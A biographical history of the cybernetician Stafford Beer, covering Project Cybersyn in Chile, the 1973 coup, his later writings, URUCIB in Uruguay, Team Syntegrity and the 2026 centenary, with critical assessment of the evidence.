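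Beer arrived in Santiago on 4 November 1971 with the manuscript of *Brain of the Firm*, which Flores's team read and adopted as their common language. On 12 November he explained the VSM to Allende, who had trained as a doctor and easily followed the comparison with the nervous system. Allende insisted that the system be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". When Beer drew the box for System 5, which he meant to represent the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people). Every published version of the scene derives from Beer's account, although Medina also interviewed his interpreter, Roberto Cañete.

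### What the team built

The plan, soon named Project Cybersyn from "cybernetics" and "synergy", had four parts: a communications network (Cybernet), software to check production figures (Cyberstride), a model of the economy (CHECO) and an operations room. Beer made eleven trips of about two weeks each to work on it. The deadlines were very short because he expected Chile's foreign reserves to run out within a year.

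The government's computing agency, ECOM, could spare time on only one mainframe, so Beer proposed connecting the factories to it by telex, a system of typewriters that send text to one another over telephone lines or radio links. According to *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from Medina's 2011 book, the state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage that the previous government had bought and never installed. With these machines, the team could begin without spending scarce foreign currency.

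Engineers visited the factories, charted how materials flowed through them and chose a few figures to watch. Beer recalled ten or a dozen for each plant, but Medina puts the usual number at about five. Many were ratios of the kind he had used at Samuel Fox, and one measured absenteeism as a sign of low morale. In his early reports, Beer promised control in "real time", but each firm sent its figures only once a day, and the team constantly had to remind managers to send them.

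Cyberstride then looked for important readings. It marked unusual figures, as a control chart does, but also estimated whether each was a single odd reading, a lasting step up or down, or the start of a trend. It used Bayesian forecasting, which gives each explanation a probability and revises it as new figures arrive.

In an invented example, a mill's index normally stands near 0.80 and one day falls to 0.60. Past experience suggests that nine in ten such falls are one-day troubles and one in ten is lasting. The next reading is also near 0.60, which happens 60 per cent of the time after a lasting fall but only 5 per cent of the time after a one-day trouble. The odds that the fall is lasting are now 0.1 × 0.6 to 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.06 to 0.045, a probability of 57 per cent. A third reading near 0.60 raises it to 94 per cent.

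Beer called the resulting warning an "algedonic" signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. It was to go first to the factory's interventor, who had a fixed time to solve the problem. If he failed, the warning went up to the committee for his industry, and then to CORFO. The time limit determines how much independence a factory has. Head office takes over problems the factory could have solved if the limit is too short, but a shortage of yarn in one mill may stop three others if it is too long.

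The London office of the accountants Arthur Andersen wrote a temporary version of Cyberstride, which produced its first printout on 21 March 1972. Beer sent a telex to a colleague: "The whole thing was impossible and we did it." ECOM's engineers, under Isaquino Benadof, worked on a permanent version, which by Beer's account went into operation that November.

CHECO never got beyond experiments. Ron Anderton, an operational researcher in England, built most of it in DYNAMO, a simulation language from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a Chilean team under Mario Grandi checked his work. It performed poorly when tested against national statistics, which the team blamed on the age of the statistics. Beer wanted to feed in each day's production figures and rerun a ten-year forecast every night, but he later called this "a dream unfulfilled". Newer figures would have solved only part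 of the problem, because production figures don't measure inflation, hoarding, strikes or a lack of foreign credit, which were Chile's worst troubles by then.

The designer Gui Bonsiepe planned the operations room, which had seven chairs in a circle facing screens on the walls. It had large buttons instead of keyboards. Beer reasoned that the men who used the room could not type, and he wanted to remove "the girl between themselves and the machinery". He also said the buttons would suit workers' committees. Staff made much of the display by hand, preparing slides before a meeting and posting warnings on a board. According to Beer, the room was in "experimental working order" on 10 January 1973, but Medina says it had very limited functions and never became operational.

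The government regularly used only the telex network. In October 1972 about 40,000 truck owners and drivers went on strike against nationalisation, and shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined them. Flores set up an emergency centre at CORFO, where 20 telex machines ran at once and, by Beer's estimate, 2,000 messages a day passed through the network. Staff learned which roads were open and where fuel and food were short. Gustavo Silva, a CORFO official, said the network made it possible to coordinate the 200 trucks whose drivers were still loyal to the government.

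The government survived, though Allende had to bring three senior officers into his cabinet. He then made Flores minister of the economy, a promotion that Flores attributed to the network's success. The network had relied on people reading and answering messages, without the forecasting software, CHECO or the unfinished operations room. The strike is therefore good evidence for the value of quick communication but not for the rest of Beer's design.

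From then on CORFO also used telex reports to write a daily summary of production, transport and shortages for the presidential palace. Its figures were several days old, but national statistics had previously taken six months to collect. The reports continued until September 1973.

### How much of industry it covered

Beer wrote in the second edition of *Brain of the Firm* (1981) that about 70 per cent of the "socio-industrial economy", or some 400 enterprises, was operating within the system by November 1972. Elsewhere he gave 75 per cent, but of a different total. Medina gives a much lower figure. By May 1973, the system had taken in 26.7 per cent of the nationalised industries "to some degree". These were just over 100 enterprises, which earned half of the sector's revenue. She took the figure from Allende's message to Congress, and the government had no reason to understate the reach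 of its own project.

The figures can be partly reconciled. If just over 100 enterprises were 26.7 per cent of the sector, the whole sector had nearly 400, which is Beer's number. Medina also writes that the telex network extended to every nationalised firm. Beer was probably counting the enterprises that could send messages, while Allende's message gave the number whose production figures had started to go through the system. By a stricter estimate, the engineers had fully modelled and connected only about twenty factories by the end, because each one took an engineer a long time. The smaller numbers matter more for a claim about cybernetic management, since a telex machine alone does not change how anyone runs a factory.

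### The dispute in *New Scientist*

The team worked without publicity until January 1973, when the British press reported on its work. Beer gave his account on 14 February in a lecture at Brighton, "Fanfare for Effective Freedom", where he said he was making every effort to devolve power. The next day Joseph Hanlon wrote in *New Scientist* that Beer believed in managing people from the top down, and that the result was "a tool that vastly increases the power at the top". Hanlon added that many people would think Beer "the supertechnocrat of them all". Beer replied with a letter calling the article a "hysterical verbal onslaught".

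In March Herbert Grosch, a computing specialist at the US National Bureau of Standards, also wrote a letter. He agreed with Hanlon that the idea was horrible, but thought it "absolutely not possible" for Beer and the Chileans to have built what they described so quickly with such primitive equipment. Grosch had advised the previous Chilean government on computing in the late 1960s, so he knew roughly what equipment it had. Beer replied that the system had done what he claimed, and that it was perhaps intolerable in Washington that "someone else got there first – in a Marxist country, on a shoestring".

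Grosch was wrong to dismiss the whole project as impossible, since the telex network carried messages every day and Cyberstride produced results. But he was right to doubt the complete system, in which daily data from most of industry would feed an economic model and a working control room. Nobody had built that system by March 1973, or by the time the project ended.

Hanlon's charge was partly about Beer's beliefs, and that part was unfair. Beer wanted workers to model their own factories because he thought nobody knew a plant better than they did. He planned simple operations rooms with blackboards on the shop floor. In March 1972 he also proposed giving a sample of households a dial to show how pleased or displeased they were during a political broadcast. The government could talk to people for hours on television, but they had no comparable way to answer. These plans all stayed on paper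 or in their early stages.

The evidence favours Hanlon's view of what the system did in practice. Benadof recalled that his office ran each day's figures and sent the results straight to CORFO without telling the interventors, which removed the period of independence that Beer had designed. The engineers had instructions to work with the workers' committees, but many talked down to the workers or dealt only with managers, and most workers never heard of Cybersyn. Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that people accepted the work as long as it "provides tools to achieve a more effective traditional management".

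One exception was MADEMSA, which made electrical appliances. Its interventor, Raimundo Beca, said staff used the new production figures as a basis for bonuses. But work on the system there stopped when Beca left, so it depended on his goodwill. Hanlon's "vastly" is also too strong, because the government regularly used only the telex network, mainly to cope with shortages.

Pickering's defence is that in the VSM each level can reject the other's plans, so orders do not simply flow downwards, a point that Hanlon and later critics overlooked. He concedes, however, that people in charge could easily switch off the mutual vetoes, and that the government ran the network this way during the strike. Werner Ulrich, a later critic, also objected to the automatic warnings, because a program reports every problem that outlasts its time limit, whereas a human manager can learn which problems to keep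 from superiors who might punish the factory for them.

Rod Thomas, of Newcastle Business School, replies that the critics never made clear what they meant by freedom, and that Allende's leadership was not hostile to political freedom or democracy. This is relevant to how Allende's government would have used the system, but not to what a different government could have done with it. Beer himself saw the risk that others could misuse it. Opposition politicians wrote to say that they liked the project apart from the workers' participation, and the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build something similar. In April 1973 he warned his colleagues that if people took the invention apart and kept only some of its tools, the result would be "an old system of government with some new tools", and the tools could become instruments of oppression.

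By then he and Flores had drifted apart. After the strike, Beer wanted to extend cybernetics beyond production to distribution, consumption and government as a whole, but Flores had concluded that no technical system could deal with a crisis on this scale. Beer's Chilean colleagues often called him a genius, but some thought these plans politically unrealistic. He also tried, without success, to find European buyers for Chilean wine, fish and crafts to bring in foreign currency.

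### The coup

On 8 September 1973 Allende asked the team to move the operations room into the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces overthrew the government and bombed the palace, where Allende died. Members of the team carried project documents out of CORFO. Soldiers later tried and failed to understand the system, and dismantled the operations room.

Anyone who had worked closely with the government was now in danger. Carlos Senna de Figueiredo, a Brazilian mathematician whom Beer had hired for the project, fled to Peru on the day of the coup. He published a book-length work there in 1974 that may have been the first to include an account of Cybersyn, according to UMBAU's *Hidden Histories of Technology and Cybernetics in Latin America*.

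Beer was in London at the time. He had prepared three codes for writing to his friends in Chile if this happened, and he set about getting the heads of the project's teams out of the country. On 8 November he wrote to the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster in Illinois that the work was "going well – 10 families". He did not name the families or say how many had already left.

Flores was in a concentration camp awaiting trial, and Beer feared that a court would have him shot or imprisoned for life. Beer wrote a statement in Flores's defence and asked von Foerster to send one too. It is unclear whether the statements made any difference. Flores spent three years in prison until Amnesty International helped negotiate his release, and then moved to the United States.

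## Wales, Toronto, university posts and honours, 1970–2002

Beer spent most of the year after the coup finding places outside Chile for members of his team. In 1974 he gave up most of what he owned. Rosenhead's obituary *Stafford Beer* describes what he had until then: a Rolls-Royce and a mansion in the London commuter belt, with a swimming pool and a dining-room waterfall that responded to sound. He moved to Cwarel Isaf, a small stone cottage in the hills of Ceredigion in mid-Wales. It had no running water, central heating or telephone line, according to Cabinet (2012).

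Friends described the move as a renunciation of worldly possessions, but this doesn't explain why he made it. Given the date, the coup probably influenced him, though he had already lost interest in safe jobs by 1969. In 1985 he told Víctor Ganón, a Uruguayan engineer, that he had lived in isolation for almost eight years and had then decided to return to the world. He was exaggerating his isolation, since in those years he taught at Manchester and Philadelphia, spent time in India and Venezuela, and published *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), his fullest account of the viable system model (VSM).

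Beer's life in Canada began with a seminar he co-taught at Concordia University in Montreal in 1981–82. Allenna Leonard became his partner and colleague around the same time. Rosenhead writes that from the mid-1980s Beer divided his time between the cottage and Toronto. According to Ganón, however, in 1985 he usually lived in Toronto and spent only three weeks a year in Wales. He must have used the cottage more in the 1990s, when he taught at Swansea and invited students to visit him at the cottage.

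### *Designing Freedom* and *Platform for Change*

Beer presented his ideas to a general audience in the 1973 Massey Lectures, an annual series on Canadian public radio, and published his lectures as *Designing Freedom*. He argued that schools, hospitals and governments were failing because their structures dated from a time when change was slower. Any such system needs time to settle after a disturbance, which Beer called its relaxation time. If a hospital needs six months to absorb a new set of rules, and the ministry issues new rules every four months, the hospital never settles.

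An institution under this pressure tends to reduce the variety of the people it deals with by giving everyone the same form and treating unusual cases as errors. By Ashby's law, this makes the institution's job easier, but the public loses freedom. Beer wanted institutions to use computers, telecommunications and cybernetics to increase their own variety instead, so that local staff could decide more for themselves.

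Beer held that the centre should restrict the parts, but only as far as the survival of the whole requires. For example, ten hospitals can each arrange their own clinics and staff rotas, but if they share one blood bank, somebody has to ration the blood in a shortage. People can then investigate how much freedom is right and design for it. Beer called an institution built on this principle a "Liberty Machine", which UMBAU describes as a network where people act on information instead of authority.

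The weak point is the phrase "survival of the whole", because somebody has to decide what the whole is and what threatens it. A government that regards every strike as a threat to the nation can use Beer's rule to justify almost any control. His answer was to involve the people concerned in deciding what the system is for, but he had not managed this on any scale in Chile.

*Platform for Change* (1975), printed on paper of four colours, collected fifteen lectures and statements, mostly from 1969 to 1973. Each applied cybernetics to a particular institution or problem. In the book, Beer denied that he was a prophet: "What I do is study the systems which society has underwritten."

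Beer addressed administrators of Britain's National Health Service in "Health and Quiet Breathing", a talk from this period. Three decades later, in *Stafford Beer in memoriam*, Thomas and van Zwanenberg (2005) used the talk to diagnose what had gone wrong with the service's strategies for managing information, and found that it explained many of the problems. They were writing in memory of a friend and teacher, though, and it is easier to fit a theory to known failures than to predict them.

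### Mexico, Venezuela and Uruguay

Beer continued to advise governments. Rosenhead counts work in 23 countries over Beer's decades as a consultant, the openDemocracy obituary *Stafford Beer* gives 22 governments, and the website of Liverpool John Moores University gives "over 20". The first two figures may both be right, since not every client was a government.

José-Carlos Mariátegui's 2025 study of these projects, *Beyond Project Cybersyn*, classes the ones in Mexico and Venezuela as failures. Beer spent more than a year in Mexico, including all of 1983, trying to improve food distribution. The money went to "aviators", Mexican slang for officials who draw a salary without doing the job. Beer explained the failure in a memo to President Miguel de la Madrid, and later told Ganón that the experience had made him a great expert in corruption. In Venezuela, his project Cybervenez collapsed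 during the economic crisis and the violent protests of 1989 known as the Caracazo.

Beer blamed the problems in Mexico partly on having a planning minister as his main client, and afterwards he wanted to work directly for a president. According to Rosenhead, he had that access in Venezuela, but it did not save the project there.

Uruguay was the main success. Ganón, who led the work there, describes it in Cuadernos de Beauchef's *Nostalgia del futuro* (2021). In 1975, while his country was under military rule, he came across *Platform for Change* in a London bookshop and told his wife that someone should try Beer's Chilean ideas in Uruguay. Ten years later a civilian, Julio María Sanguinetti, became president. The presidency had no computers, and Sanguinetti put Ganón in charge of introducing them. Ganón found the address of the cottage in *Who's Who* and wrote to offer Beer a second chance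 in Latin America. Beer happened to be there and replied, "I have been waiting for twelve years for just such a letter".

Beer made four visits to Montevideo in 1986 and 1987, a little over three months in all. At a meeting on 3 July 1986, Sanguinetti showed him a page of about a dozen favourite figures from the central bank's monthly report. They included litres of milk delivered to the national dairy cooperative, bus tickets sold in Montevideo, cement consumption and building permits. Sanguinetti said that as a politician he wanted to know how people were doing, and that he had colleagues to study the financial series. The project took the name URUCIB that same day, from "Uruguay" and "cybernetics".

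URUCIB had nearly the same parts as Cybersyn:

- A data network, which ran over the telex lines, collected figures from computers in government bodies and sent them to the presidency.
- A program called Cyberfilter did the job that Cyberstride had done in Chile.
- The VSM guided the choice of what to measure.
- A Management Centre in the presidential suite displayed the results on large screens, which the user controlled with an infrared keypad.

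In Chile, people had punched the telexed figures on to cards for a shared mainframe, and Ganón writes that it could take more than two weeks to get from factory data to a decision. URUCIB handled everything electronically on a dedicated personal computer, so the president could learn what had happened the day before.

Beer and the Uruguayans disagreed about what to put into it. Beer wanted every index to come from flow charts of how organisations produced things, as in Chile, because he thought ordinary statistics would not reveal instability early enough. Ganón's team also wanted financial figures and the president's favourite figures. Ganón thought Beer's rule left out markets and customers.

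For example, an index of litres of milk processed against a dairy's capacity can locate a blockage in the plant, but it does not show a loss of customers. Total deliveries fall in either case, but the total alone does not show why. A dairy manager needs the index, while a president mainly needs early notice that something has changed, so Ganón's wider selection was the better choice for this client.

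After his last visit, Beer reported to the United Nations Development Programme that progress was so slow that the project would take many years. He also asked to be called a consultant instead of co-director, because he did not control the work. The team finished the project nine months later, in August 1988, and handed it to Sanguinetti in October.

Sanguinetti used URUCIB until he left office in 1990. His successor, Luis Alberto Lacalle, from the opposing party, used it throughout his five-year term. Uruguay also supplied the software to the province of Buenos Aires, the presidency of Nicaragua, where it was still running in 2005, and the presidency of Argentina. Ganón calls it Uruguay's first software export.

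Most of this account comes from the man who ran the project, but the system was probably useful, since several governments of different parties chose to keep it. There are no figures on whether it improved their decisions. The Uruguayans deserve the credit for the software, as UMBAU stresses, but Ganón himself writes that URUCIB would not have existed without Beer and the Chilean project.

Mariátegui cites Uruguay and later projects in Colombia under the cybernetician Angela Espinosa as evidence that the VSM can promote real democracy within organisations. Ganón's account gives little support for this in Uruguay. In Chile, Beer had wanted warnings to reach a factory's own manager first, but in Uruguay they went automatically to the president's suite, and Beer asked that nobody delay or censor them. He did urge the team to include democratic and social indices from the opening day, because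 he feared people would otherwise see the project as technocratic. He also used his second visit to write up his design as a general method, which appeared in 1989 as a chapter subtitled "How to run a country".

### Team Syntegrity

Beer's last major invention was a procedure for group discussion without a hierarchy, which he described in *Beyond Dispute: The Invention of Team Syntegrity* (1994). He had noticed that the good ideas at a conference come from conversations in the corridors and the bar, and he wanted a formal event that worked the same way.

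The procedure follows the geometry of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, 30 edges and 12 corners. Each edge stands for a person and each corner for a topic, which has its own team. An edge joins two corners, so each person belongs to two teams. Five edges meet at every corner, so each team has five members. The two ways of counting the places agree:

30 people × 2 teams = 12 teams × 5 members = 60 places

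Each person therefore works directly with 4 + 4 = 8 of the other 29. Ideas reach the rest through shared members. If the housing team makes a proposal, its five members can take it to five other teams at their next meetings. Members of those teams can then take it to five more, whose members can take it to the last team, at the opposite corner. Beer called this reverberation. Everyone belongs to the same number of teams, so nobody has a central position from which to control the result.

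The participants first agree on the twelve topics and state their preferences. Twelve topics make 66 possible pairs, but the icosahedron has only 30 edges, so some people cannot have the two topics they most want. A computer program searches for the allocation that best suits the group.

The Cybernetics Society says Beer chose the icosahedron because it is the largest structure in which all participants can have similar positions and perspectives. This is correct among regular solids, since none has more than 30 edges. The dodecahedron also has 30 edges, but only three meet at each of its 20 corners, so it would produce 20 teams of three.

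In 1990 Beer and Leonard tried the method on a small left-wing organisation in Britain. One of its members describes the event in the openDemocracy obituary. The participants began by building icosahedra from cocktail sticks and jelly babies. A full session takes thirty people three and a half days, but this one took longer because the organisers were still sorting out the computer program. The participants felt they had understood things they might not have learned in two or three years of ordinary decision-making, and had reached agreements deeper than the usual consensus.

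This report comes from admirers and has no comparison group that spent the same time in ordinary meetings, and three and a half days of serious discussion might help any divided organisation. The geometry gives the people in the room equal positions, but it doesn't affect who gets invited or whether anyone with a budget acts on the conclusions. Beer hoped the method could even serve world government. In June 2003, the year after his death, friends and practitioners met at the University of Hull to discuss what to do with his legacy, and one team considered how to use the method to stop wars.

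### Universities and societies

Beer never had a conventional academic career, but he had long part-time connections with universities. He was visiting professor of cybernetics at Manchester Business School from 1969 to 1993. In 1970 he studied how the school was organised and proposed restructuring its management along the lines of the VSM. According to Clive Holtham, in a talk listed in Metaphorum's 2026 conference programme, Beer wanted to judge a business school by what its graduates later improved as managers and gave no weight to league tables. According to the same programme, he was an adjunct professor at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, from 1972 to 1987.

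The Concordia seminar had the clearest effect on his writing. He dedicated *Diagnosing the System for Organizations* (1985) to the students in that class. The book is a short step-by-step guide to the VSM, written partly in reply to critics who had called his earlier books opaque and hard to apply.

In the mid-1990s he taught a third-year undergraduate course in managerial cybernetics at Swansea. Rob Passmore, who took it, recalls in the openDemocracy obituary that the class soon divided over Beer's showmanship. Beer also held visiting posts at Durham and Sunderland.

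Liverpool John Moores University's *Professor Stafford Beer 1926* dates Beer's honorary professorship of organisational transformation there to 1989, while his curriculum vitae gives 1990. The university was still Liverpool Polytechnic in both years, so lists that call it Liverpool John Moores use its later name. It now keeps his collection of books, papers, paintings and models.

Beer's presidency of the Operational Research Society in 1970–71 was turbulent. He began a complete rethink of the society's structure, including a register of practitioners to guarantee their professional competence. The members rejected the register after his term had ended, so the dissent fell to his successor, Keith Tocher, whom Beer had hired at United Steel. A likely difficulty was that operational research had recruited from many sciences and had no common qualification. Beer himself had no degree, which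 would have made it hard to fit him into a register based on examinations.

Beer was also president of the Society for General Systems Research, now the International Society for the Systems Sciences, and of the World Organization of Systems and Cybernetics, a post he still held when he died. These societies suited his later interests better than the OR society did. Rosenhead thinks British OR people knew too little of Beer's international reputation, partly because Beer had turned towards systems thinking. He also says Beer felt unappreciated by the British government and establishment.

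Besides the Lanchester Prize, Beer received the McCulloch Plaque of the American Society for Cybernetics and honorary doctorates from Concordia, St Gallen in Switzerland, Valladolid in Spain and Glamorgan in Wales. His DSc from Sunderland, awarded in 2000 when he was 73, was not honorary, and his openDemocracy obituary says he was tremendously proud of it. Rosenhead writes that it ended Beer's singular distinction of having no first degree, although strictly he never took one. Beer died in Toronto on 23 August 2002, a month before his 76th birthday.

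### The centenary

Beer would have turned 100 on 25 September 2026. Metaphorum, a cooperative that develops his work, organised most of the celebrations, including a conference at Manchester's business school that month. According to Metaphorum's *Stafford Beer the Cybernician*, the programme also included sessions at the meetings of the International Society for the Systems Sciences, the American Society for Cybernetics and the Operational Research Society. INDEP's *Documentary Marks Centenary Of Stafford Beer's Birth* (2026) announced a documentary by Boyan Angelov that brought together Beer's family, colleagues and scholars.

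The conference also launched a Festschrift, *100 Years of Stafford Beer*, edited by Espinosa, Markus Schwaninger and José Pérez-Ríos. Its summary in INDEP's *New Book Celebrates Centenary Of Stafford Beer's Birth, Cybernetic Theories And Legacy* (2026) calls the VSM the strongest organisation theory and methodology the editors know of. The book is a tribute, and most of its contributors have built their careers on Beer's methods.

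In a conference talk whose results outsiders could check, Juliana Mariano Alves described using the VSM to examine two organisations that manage river basins in the Tocantins-Araguaia region of Brazil. She found weak coordination and little monitoring, among other faults. Over the next four to five years, investment in water policy instruments there rose from 40,000 reais to 1 million, and the region gained a new river basin agency. The timing fits her view that the diagnosis prompted the changes, but without similar basins for comparison, one cannot tell how much would have happened anyway.

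David Teece, an economist known for his theory of how firms adapt to new markets, came from outside Beer's circle. He argued that a firm can be "Beer-viable and Teece-dead", meaning that it runs soundly but always loses to its competitors. He also thought that AI removes the constraint that stopped Beer, because software can now carry out and check the routines by which a firm adapts. This interest from a leading management theorist is fairly new. Martin Pfiffner, who helped bring Team Syntegrity to Europe in the 1990s, recalled how hard it was to persuade managers to take the VSM seriously.

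Beer also has readers who belong to neither group. The writer Dan Davies published the fourth part of an occasional series on Beer's works in November 2026. In *the go of the thing*, Davies (2026) admires Beer but dislikes his habit of coining words from Greek and Latin. The Festschrift's editors say readers face a more practical obstacle because Beer's original books are expensive and hard to find. They made their own book free to download.
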